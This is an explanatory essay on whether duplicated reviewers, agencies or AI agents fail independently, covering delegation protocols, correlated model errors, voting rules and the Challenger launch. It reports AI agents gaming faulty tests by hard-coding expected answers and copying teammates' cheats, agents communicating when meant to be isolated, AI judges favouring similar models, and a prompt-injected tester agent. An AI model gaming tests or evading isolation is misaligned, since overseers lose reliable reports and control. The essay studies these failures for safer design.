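The main advantage AI systems have over government is that they can enforce coordination. Nine agencies could sign an agreement on power lines and carry on as before, but software can block a worker from editing a file that another worker has claimed.

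A worker claims a task by putting its name beside it on the shared list before starting. The software has to check that the task is free and record the claim in a single step, or two workers could claim it at once. Claims should also expire, because a crashed worker would otherwise block the task forever. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup in advance to take over if the first AI agent misses a deadline, and saving partial work so that the backup doesn't have to start again. They also suggest a waiting period before a task can change hands again, to stop barely qualified agents from passing it back and forth.

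In an open market, AI agents would bid for tasks instead. In one sample bid from the paper, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 in five minutes and backs the offer with a 50-cent deposit. Claims and bids both prevent duplication, so a user who wants a second opinion should list the task twice.

Tomašev and colleagues want the orchestrator to delegate a task only if its result can be checked, and otherwise to split the task further. "Build a payment page" is hard to check as a whole, but software can test whether the page charges the right tax on 200 sample orders and rejects expired cards. The contract for each task states what evidence the worker must provide, and a worker that can't provide it has to decline the task.

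This resembles a duty to answer, but with a test result in place of a written reply. It also takes effort to arrange, and Tomašev and colleagues would skip it for short, low-risk tasks. Splitting has limits too, because all the parts of a page can pass their tests while the page as a whole confuses customers. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026), a later article by one of the researchers and a colleague at Google Cloud, acknowledges that some work will always need subjective judgment and suggests using human experts' time there.

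An AI agent that passes on part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. Suppose an orchestrator agent can change every file in a shop's codebase. It gives a payment worker permission to change only the payment folder, and that worker gives a tester permission only to read it. If a prompt injection takes over the tester, it can't change any files. Tomašev and colleagues propose enforcing these limits with digital tokens that let each holder add restrictions but not remove them.

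It is hard to know in advance what permissions a worker will need. If they are too narrow, the worker has to stop and ask, and a person who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them. For dangerous actions, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval.

When the payment worker hires a tester, the orchestrator may not be able to watch the tester directly. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, the payment worker checks the tester's work and signs a report on it. The orchestrator then checks the payment worker's own work and the signed report. The payment worker is responsible for both, even if the tester is at fault. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true, so the orchestrator should still repeat some of the checks itself.

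Logs can also record instructions that nobody questioned. Tomasev and Yadav borrow the term "zone of indifference" from Chester Barnard, a business executive who wrote about management in 1938. The zone is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For AI agents this range is wide, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down a long chain. The remedy is a form of consultation, in which an agent that receives an ambiguous request asks the sender what it means.

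A shared log can also make a check less reliable, because an AI reviewer that reads another's notes may just agree with them. The developer can avoid this by letting each reviewer see the log only after it has submitted its own verdict. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifying work that is hard to check by asking several AI agents and rewarding those that side with the majority, which could make the problem worse. An agent that responds to the reward and expects the others to make a particular mistake would do better by making it too, much like a budget office that copies its rival's forecast.

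### What has been tested

Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. They call their extensions to existing software illustrative and did not test a team of AI agents with and without these extensions. Tomasev and Yadav write that the study "prove[s]" how delegation involves intelligence, but they report no tests either.

Several of the proposal's components predate it and have a track record elsewhere. Computer scientists described auctions for dividing tasks among programs in 1980, and tokens that allow restrictions to be added in 2014. This makes the components more credible, but it doesn't show that a language model can write a good contract or choose the right restrictions. Widely used standards lacked some of what the proposal needs when the paper appeared in February 2026. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, had no built-in way to limit a permission to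 read-only access. Under A2A, a Google standard that AI agents use to exchange tasks, a task counted as finished once the worker marked it finished.

Of the four measures, narrowing permissions probably needs the least new evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Contracts need more evidence. A fair test would give the same team the same jobs with and without contracts, and count both the errors the contracts prevent and the tokens spent writing and checking them.

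## Whether duplicates fail independently

A second inspector, budget office or AI reviewer is useful as a backup only if it gets right some of what the first gets wrong. The usual calculation for duplication assumes that failures are independent, so that three delegates who each fail one time in ten all fail together only one time in a thousand. But most duplicates share something that could make them fail together, such as a power supply, a textbook or, for copies of an AI model, everything the model learned in training.

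### The engineers' model

Engineers call such joint failures common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of them, starting with a 1975 reactor safety report. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include them in calculations. It assumes that all the components fail whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software.

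Suppose each of *n* duplicates fails with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those failures comes from a cause common to all of them. The chance that all *n* fail is then about

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)*ⁿ*.

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that every duplicate fails for its own reasons. With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the total is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3 in 100. That is about 30 times what the rate would be if the duplicates failed independently.

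| Share of failures with a common cause | Two duplicates all fail | Three all fail | Ten all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding duplicates can't reduce the rate below *bp*. If 30 percent of failures have a common cause, going from three duplicates to ten barely lowers the rate, while cutting the common share to 10 percent lowers the rate for three duplicates by about two thirds.

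A second delegate can still be worth paying for. For example, if a legislature loses $10 million when food inspection fails and pays $200,000 a year for each agency, then with *b* = 0.3 a second agency saves it about $650,000 a year, compared with $900,000 under independence. A third saves only about $46,000, which is less than it costs, so the legislature should stop at two, as it should under independence.

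The model is crude because a common cause often affects some duplicates but not others. It also gives no value for *b*, which someone has to measure.

### Programs written by separate people

The classic measurement comes from software. Some engineers had proposed that several people write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. They assumed the versions would fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

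Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

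Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 shared failures if the programs failed independently.

Programs written at different universities failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those cases too. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles.

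Knight and Leveson thought that duplicates may fail together because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Another possibility was that ordinary testing catches one person's unusual mistakes but misses misunderstandings that many people share. If so, careful screening improves each duplicate but raises the proportion of its remaining failures that all the duplicates share.

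The experiment used students and short programs, and supporters of the method criticized it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the experiment. The original paper concluded only that the gain from voting among programs may be smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that voting is useless.

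### What agencies have in common

Knight and Leveson let the students consult any reference books they liked, reasoning that separate organizations might use the same sources too. Agencies do share sources: the EPA and NHTSA worked from common figures for their joint car rule, and rival intelligence analysts may depend on the same intercepts. Shared information is probably the most dangerous thing for two agencies to have in common, because one false report can mislead careful people at both. If a meat packer falsifies its temperature records, two inspectorates that rely on those records will both pass the plant, but an inspector who measures the temperatures directly may catch the problem.

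Inspectors who took the same course will also tend to check and skip the same things. Hiring from different professions helps up to a point. A toxicologist and an economist who review a pesticide will notice different problems, but if one looks only at health and the other only at cost, neither is a backup for the other. A second inspector is most useful when they know enough to judge the same question but approach it with different habits.

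Some shared causes of failure have nothing to do with expertise. A lapse in federal funding or an order from the president can affect many agencies at once, however different their staff are. In the Bay Area, trains kept running during a bus strike partly because bus and train workers had separate employers and labor contracts.

How independently two agencies fail is hard to measure, because they seldom judge the same cases often enough for anyone to count their joint mistakes. Budget forecasts are an exception, and there the two offices' errors were closely correlated. A legislature that wanted a figure for food safety could send both inspectorates to the same 500 plants, without telling either what the other had found, and see how many of the faults discovered later were missed by both.

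### AI agents repeat the experiment

The evidence on AI models is much better because researchers can collect thousands of answers from them cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of model, coding tool and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests.

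Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Writing the programs in different languages often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs that used different languages and in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

The most common mistake was in how the program decided whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can hold them.

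Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, a group also failed 419 times, hardly fewer than the 429 for a single program. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two or more share.

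Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, similarly found that voting among programs helped less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. They tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A single program was entirely correct 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five was entirely correct 91 percent of the time. This gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have brought, and only 24 percent when all five programs came from one model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed, so a developer can't get much diversity by rewording the request.

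The groups of five programs from one model were right 94 percent of the time, more often than the mixed groups. This is probably because more of the stronger models' programs survived the initial screening, so those models filled more of the single-model groups. A group with good members can be the better choice even if it gains little from voting.

### Copies, relatives and rivals

Two papers from 2025 showed that different AI models make many of the same mistakes. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. That baseline is a little unfair because some wrong answers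 are more plausible than others, but if the same plausible answer misleads both models, their errors still have a common cause.

Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen AI model to rank résumés, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and every firm should have rejected them. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next is more likely to do the same.

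Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a better measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement says little. The basic measure is therefore

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

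If those two models agreed on 91 percent of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigned to each answer.

They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate. The bias remained after they accounted for accuracy. A user who has one AI agent check another's work should therefore consider how similar the two are as well as how good the checker is, because a similar checker may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

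Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model again usually produced nearly the same verdicts, and a majority vote of three such copies was hardly better than one copy. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's formula, a committee of unlimited size whose members are each right 80 percent of the time and correlate at 0.6 is still wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one member.

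This seems to conflict with the success of MAKER, which used copies of one small model to make a million moves without an error. The difference probably lies in the kind of mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. Errors by copies of one model had a correlation of 0.91, but almost no correlation remained after the researchers subtracted the model's usual error on each question. Combining answers from more copies averages out the random part of an error but leaves the usual part. If a model usually estimates that a warehouse holds 4,000 boxes when it holds 10,000, combining answers from 30 copies will give a steady answer of about 4,000. In MAKER, the copies' mistakes were mostly random because the moves were simple and the instructions complete.

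The evidence on models from the same developer is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), AI judges checked product descriptions, and pairs from the same family were clearly more alike than other pairs. Some of the same-family pairs seem to have been one model given different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and found almost no such difference. The table gives the average correlations. The researchers measured them differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

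| | Copies of one model | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai | 0.84 | no clear difference from other pairs | about 0.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | no clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |
| *SynthAVE* | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |

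Replacing a copy with a different model therefore helps a good deal, but it is much less clear that the other model has to come from another company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that using a checker from a second model family did not reduce shared errors, although the researchers had expected it to. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one did help, though they tried only six arrangements.

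The size of the overlap also depends on the task and the scoring, so a single number for how alike AI models are probably reflects only one test. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models rose and fell together on a route-planning problem, with correlations of up to 0.50, but moved in opposite directions on a problem about molecules, with correlations as low as −0.45. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between models from six companies on 41 questions, which fell to 0.21 when the answers were marked differently.

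### How many opinions a panel contains

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right at least 91 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence implies. Their average correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges.

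Pairs of one of these stronger models and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone. On a second set of questions, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71 percent to 68. Weak models add independent votes partly by making mistakes that strong models don't, and those mistakes don't help the user.

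In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the panel.

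The same calculation gave 5.8 votes for human annotators, which suggests that people are more varied. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a mistake made by most of them would not be counted. Forecasting gives a cleaner comparison because predictions can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among older models from three companies, and cites earlier work that found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

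A panel's majority vote can be wrong even when one of its members is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. If the user can check answers, for instance by looking up the statute, a varied panel is much more useful than its majority vote alone.

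### Mistakes that spread by contact

Everything so far concerns AI models that answered separately. Models that can see each other's work can also fail together by picking up each other's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. They were told not to tailor the code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

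Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

By a rough calculation, three agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently, would all cheat on about one job in 2,900. If instead the first cheats at that rate and the other two each follow an accepted cheat 94 percent of the time, all three would cheat on about one job in 16.

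Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. This may be partly because the record showed the agents code that passed, which no honest program could do. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so peer pressure from a teammate isn't necessary.

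Cheating also rose to 30 of 68 among agents working alone that were told their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. A line like this in every agent's instructions is an ordinary common cause of failure, and it works without any contact between agents.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the first round after it started, 11 percent of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When all the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

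Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat and the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, 20 percent of agents cheated. After the same warning about an accepted cheat, 82 percent did. Vaid suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before it accepts the work.

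Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed team might therefore contain a member that resists a bad example, but brand is not a safe guide to which member that will be. Vaid notes that in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the first cheats were planted, so the results don't show how often this kind of cheating would start in ordinary work.

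The obvious protection is to keep duplicates apart until each has finished, but developers can't assume they will stay apart. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

### How to find out what a mixed team is worth

Most of these measurements come from short questions with known answers, while people increasingly use AI agents for long jobs. A better test would give several hundred realistic jobs to four teams: copies of one model, models from one developer, models from several developers, and the best single model, allowed as many attempts as the other teams have members. All four should have the same budget, and the models should be about equally accurate, since otherwise a mixed team may do worse because it contains a weaker model. Each team should do the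 jobs twice, once with its members working separately and once with a shared record. Comparing the two runs would show how much of a team's diversity remains when its members share a record.

The researchers would need to count the jobs on which every member fails as well as the jobs the team gets wrong. If a mixed team gets many jobs wrong but its members rarely all fail on the same job, they collectively know enough, and the problem is how the team chooses between their answers.

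Developers could also test candidate models on a sample of the task and select a team whose members fail on different items, as *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) proposes. Li and Hai's results suggest that such measurements carry over to new questions of the same kind. They estimated shared errors on half of their questions and used them to predict committees' losses on the other half. The predictions explained 97 percent of the variation, compared with 84 percent for predictions that assumed independence. Predicting joint failures on unsampled tasks would be even more useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports some success at this with 38 models, using a measure of how differently the models seem to produce their answers.

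Mixing different models can also weaken coordination, and the test should account for this. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated less well than teams of identical models, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mixed teams usually did better on the parts of the task that needed no coordination, and five of the six ended up with almost the same total score as the identical-model teams.

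No experiment of this size can show that a team is reliable enough for work where failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 percent confident that a team fails less than once in a million jobs, a tester would have to watch about three million jobs without a failure. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that testing can't justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates must be that low, and that the other arguments for independence weren't strong enough to replace testing.

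## Whether to duplicate the power to act or the power to refuse

The number of joint failures depends on which errors count as failures. A food inspector can approve a dirty factory or close a clean one. An AI agent can delete a file its user needs, or leave a dangerous file in place because a reviewer refused to let it act. A second delegate usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common, so whether an arrangement is "more reliable" depends on which error matters.

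### Who has to approve

Suppose a reviewer must approve each action before an AI agent takes it. The reviewer approves one in ten bad actions and blocks one in ten good ones. A user who adds a second, equally accurate reviewer has to decide what happens when the two disagree.

Suppose each reviewer independently misjudges 10 percent of good actions and 10 percent of bad ones. If either of two reviewers may approve, a bad action gets through unless both catch it, which happens 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²). The pair blocks a good action only when both are wrong, 1 percent of the time. If both must approve, they let through 1 percent of bad actions and block 19 percent of good ones. If two of three must approve, they let through 2.8 percent of bad actions and block 2.8 percent of good ones.

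All of this assumes that the reviewers err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, requiring both approvals would let through 5.5 percent of bad actions instead of 1 percent.

The table applies the rules to 1,000 proposed actions, 900 good and 100 bad. To save effort, each further reviewer checks an action only if the earlier verdicts haven't decided the outcome.

| Rule | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked | Reviews needed |
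|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 19 | 9 | 1,180 |
| Both of two | 1 | 171 | 1,820 |
| Majority of three | 2.8 | 25.2 | 2,180 |

The economists Sah and Stiglitz introduced this comparison of organizations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They called the series arrangement a hierarchy, because a project goes up to the next level only if the level below approves it. They called the parallel arrangement a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, as when an inventor whom one bank turns down can try another. They used "type I error" for rejecting a good project, but Li and Hai, who applied the theory to AI reviewers, use it for accepting a bad one. The terms "wrong approval" and "wrong refusal" avoid this confusion.

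Which rule is best depends on how harmful each error is. In the table, letting either reviewer approve is the best of the three group rules if a wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal. Majority rule is best if a wrong approval does between 1 and 81 times as much harm, and requiring both reviewers to approve is best above 81. These thresholds ignore the resources the reviews use. They also depend on how many of the proposals are bad, because a team that rarely proposes anything bad has less to gain from a veto.

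Sah and Stiglitz later proved, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), that majority rule is optimal when reviewers are equally prone to both errors and approving every proposal would produce neither a net gain nor a net loss. The example meets these conditions when a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. They also showed that the number of approvals required should rise with the size of the group, but more slowly than the group grows. If one approval were enough in a group of ten, 65 percent of bad actions would get through.

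In Li and Hai's data, setting the number of required approvals by how serious each kind of error is seems to matter more than refining the rule further. Their measure of loss counts both kinds of error, weighted by seriousness. Average loss was 60.25 when a majority was always required and 52.50 when the number of approvals depended on the weights. Also allowing for the models' shared errors reduced it only slightly more, to 50.77.

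Sah and Stiglitz's calculation holds a reviewer's error rates fixed, whatever the structure. In their 1986 model, though, reviewers set a bar that projects must clear, and a higher bar reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. A reviewer who knows that someone else will check may set a lower bar, which would undo part of the protection. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* extends the theory to structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy.

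### NASA and the Challenger launch

Landau's defense of redundancy was mostly about keeping a system working. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended it to cover two errors a space agency can make, launching when it should wait and waiting when it could safely launch, and applied it to NASA before and after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Parallel units protect against needless waiting, while a series of checks protects against a bad launch. Removing a check from the series makes a disaster more likely, even though the agency may look more dependable for years because it delays fewer flights.

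NASA's safety organization had lost such a check once before. According to CAIB, the board that investigated the later loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA had an office of reliability and quality assurance in the early 1960s, funded by the human space flight program. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organization charts, and for the next few years contractors and project offices oversaw risk themselves in a "loose federation". This happened more than 20 years before the Challenger accident, so it can't explain that accident, but it illustrates the kind of change that matters.

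The decision to launch Challenger is a more relevant example, because it illustrates why two approvals protect no better than one if the second person sees only what the first passes on. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, describes how engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket motors, warned the night before the launch that cold could freeze the rubber rings sealing the joints. Company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that managers at Thiokol and Marshall had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to inform senior shuttle officials. Those officials could have stopped the launch but had not heard the best reason to do so.

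Others blame something besides structure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat the rings' odd behavior in cold weather as normal, and the agency was also pushing for 24 flights a year. In the reviewer example, both would raise every reviewer's rate of wrong approvals. If that rate rose from 10 to 60 percent, two reviewers in series would approve 36 percent of bad actions, so a sound structure would not have protected NASA from a bad habit that all its managers shared.

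*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) makes the broader criticism that research on accidents in organizations confuses reliability with safety. It criticizes two other schools of thought, but the point applies to Heimann's subject too. An organization can follow its launch procedure perfectly every time and still launch something dangerous if the procedure doesn't include checking whether the rubber seals are too cold.

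Desveaux (2001) was more favorable and found the arguments in Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, convincing. That book also covers the FDA's handling of AIDS drugs, where the two errors are approving a harmful drug and withholding a useful one. Heimann describes politicians who demand that an agency not hold up new technology but also never have an accident. Heimann's distinction between the errors seems right, and it fills a gap in Landau's account. It is harder to test as an explanation of the Challenger accident, because comparing one organization before and after one accident can't separate the effects of its structure from those of its culture and schedule.

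### Nine agencies and a power line

A long series of checks has the opposite problem. When the law requires agencies to concur, each one can veto the decision. Suppose a power line across federal land needed approval from all nine agencies that signed the permit agreements in Freeman and Rossi's example, and each agency independently made the mistake of refusing 10 percent of good lines. Together they would block 61 percent of good lines.

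Requiring nine approvals protects against a harmful line much less than the simple formula suggests. If nine independent reviewers each wrongly approve such a line 10 percent of the time, the chance that all nine do so is one in a billion. But that formula requires all nine to be looking for the same fault, and these agencies have different jobs. If a line would destroy the habitat of a rare bird, perhaps only the wildlife agency would notice, and it would miss the problem 10 percent of the time. The line would then get through about 4 percent of the time, and the improvement from 10 to 4 percent would come entirely from the other eight agencies, which would see nothing wrong but sometimes refuse it by mistake. Requiring specialists to concur therefore has all the drawbacks of a series but provides little of the redundancy.

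The agencies' incentives may make it worse. A land manager gets blamed if a line spoils a park but gets little credit for cheaper electricity two states away, so refusing or asking for another study is safer. The result is often delay or a longer route rather than a flat refusal. The 2009 agreement's deadlines may shorten the wait for each answer, but they don't reduce the number of agencies that can refuse. Congress could go further by treating silence after a deadline as consent, so that an agency would have to state its objection in time for it to count.

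Majority voting has its own problems when the parties have different interests. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports simulations in which several parties shared a decision rule, kept private exceptions to it, and voted on changes. With a two-of-three majority, two parties passed a change that didn't affect them but harmed the third. When the rule required everyone's consent and the parties had noisy data, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 trials. The veto also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit at 37, when it was 38.

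The rule that worked in these simulations let a veto stand only if an independent tester had measured the disputed cases again. This required the parties to disclose between 1 and 13 records. A power line would be harder to test, but it seems sound to require anyone who uses a veto to produce evidence that someone else can check.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

The reviewer example assumes that both errors are equally common, but measurements of AI reviewers rarely show that. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or proposed changes to a program, for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). AI agents had written the patches for Django, a tool for building websites, and all passed the ordinary tests. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the code and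 run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches approved, low effort | Wrong patches approved, high effort | Correct patches refused, low effort | Correct patches refused, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6% | 9% |
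| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 11% |

More effort reduced wrong approvals in all three models, though for Sonnet the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At low effort, Opus sometimes answered without any reasoning, and it approved the patch every time it did. Even at the best setting, the reviewer approved nearly half the wrong patches. If about 17 percent of incoming patches were wrong, as in one large set of Django patches, a careful Opus reviewer would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83 to 91 percent. That is useful at about 12 cents a review, but it is a weak safeguard for anything dangerous.

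These figures may understate how well a reviewer can do. The strict tests sometimes check for behavior that nobody asked for, and one AI coder judged that they did so for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong. Some of the "wrong" approvals may therefore have been right. Shen and colleagues also chose patches that had passed the ordinary tests despite being wrong, so a reviewer would presumably do better on a typical mixture of patches.

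Wrong approvals are the main problem here. Requiring approval from two independent reviewers, each as good as Opus at high effort, would cut them from 45 to about 21 percent and raise wrong refusals from 6 to 11 percent. But a second copy of Opus would probably add little except cost, because Opus didn't change any verdicts when it reviewed 20 of the patches again.

Other studies found the opposite bias. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on shorter programs and found that they often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt was elaborate. In some settings, wrong approvals fell to zero. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Shen and colleagues set a lenient standard, telling their reviewers to refuse a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant defect. A user can make a reviewer much stricter or more lenient by rewriting the prompt,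 without adding another reviewer.

Extra evidence can also change how readily a reviewer approves actions without improving its ability to tell good ones from bad. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small Llama model approved a faulty patch in all five of its votes, then rejected it in all five after receiving a list of warning signs about the patch. But with the same kind of evidence, the model also rejected 75.5 percent of acceptable patches, which a test using only faulty patches would not have shown.

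Some errors come from cases that are hard for anyone. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports on an AI judge that recognized 93 percent of valid patches. Of its 22 wrong approvals, 14 were for patches that the human raters had disagreed about. Other errors have simpler causes. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 37 percent of wrong approvals to bugs the judge missed, such as the absence of a check that the instructions had explicitly asked for. Some wrong refusals were based on code the judge couldn't see, which a user can fix by giving it access to the whole project.

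### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

If an AI agent runs a useless search or drafts useless code, it does little harm, because the user loses a few cents and ignores the result. Blocking a good search may do more harm, because the team might never find a fact it needed. For this kind of work, it makes sense to duplicate the power to act, so that several agents can search or draft without asking anyone. Searches do need a limit on what agents send to outside websites, since a query can reveal a customer's name.

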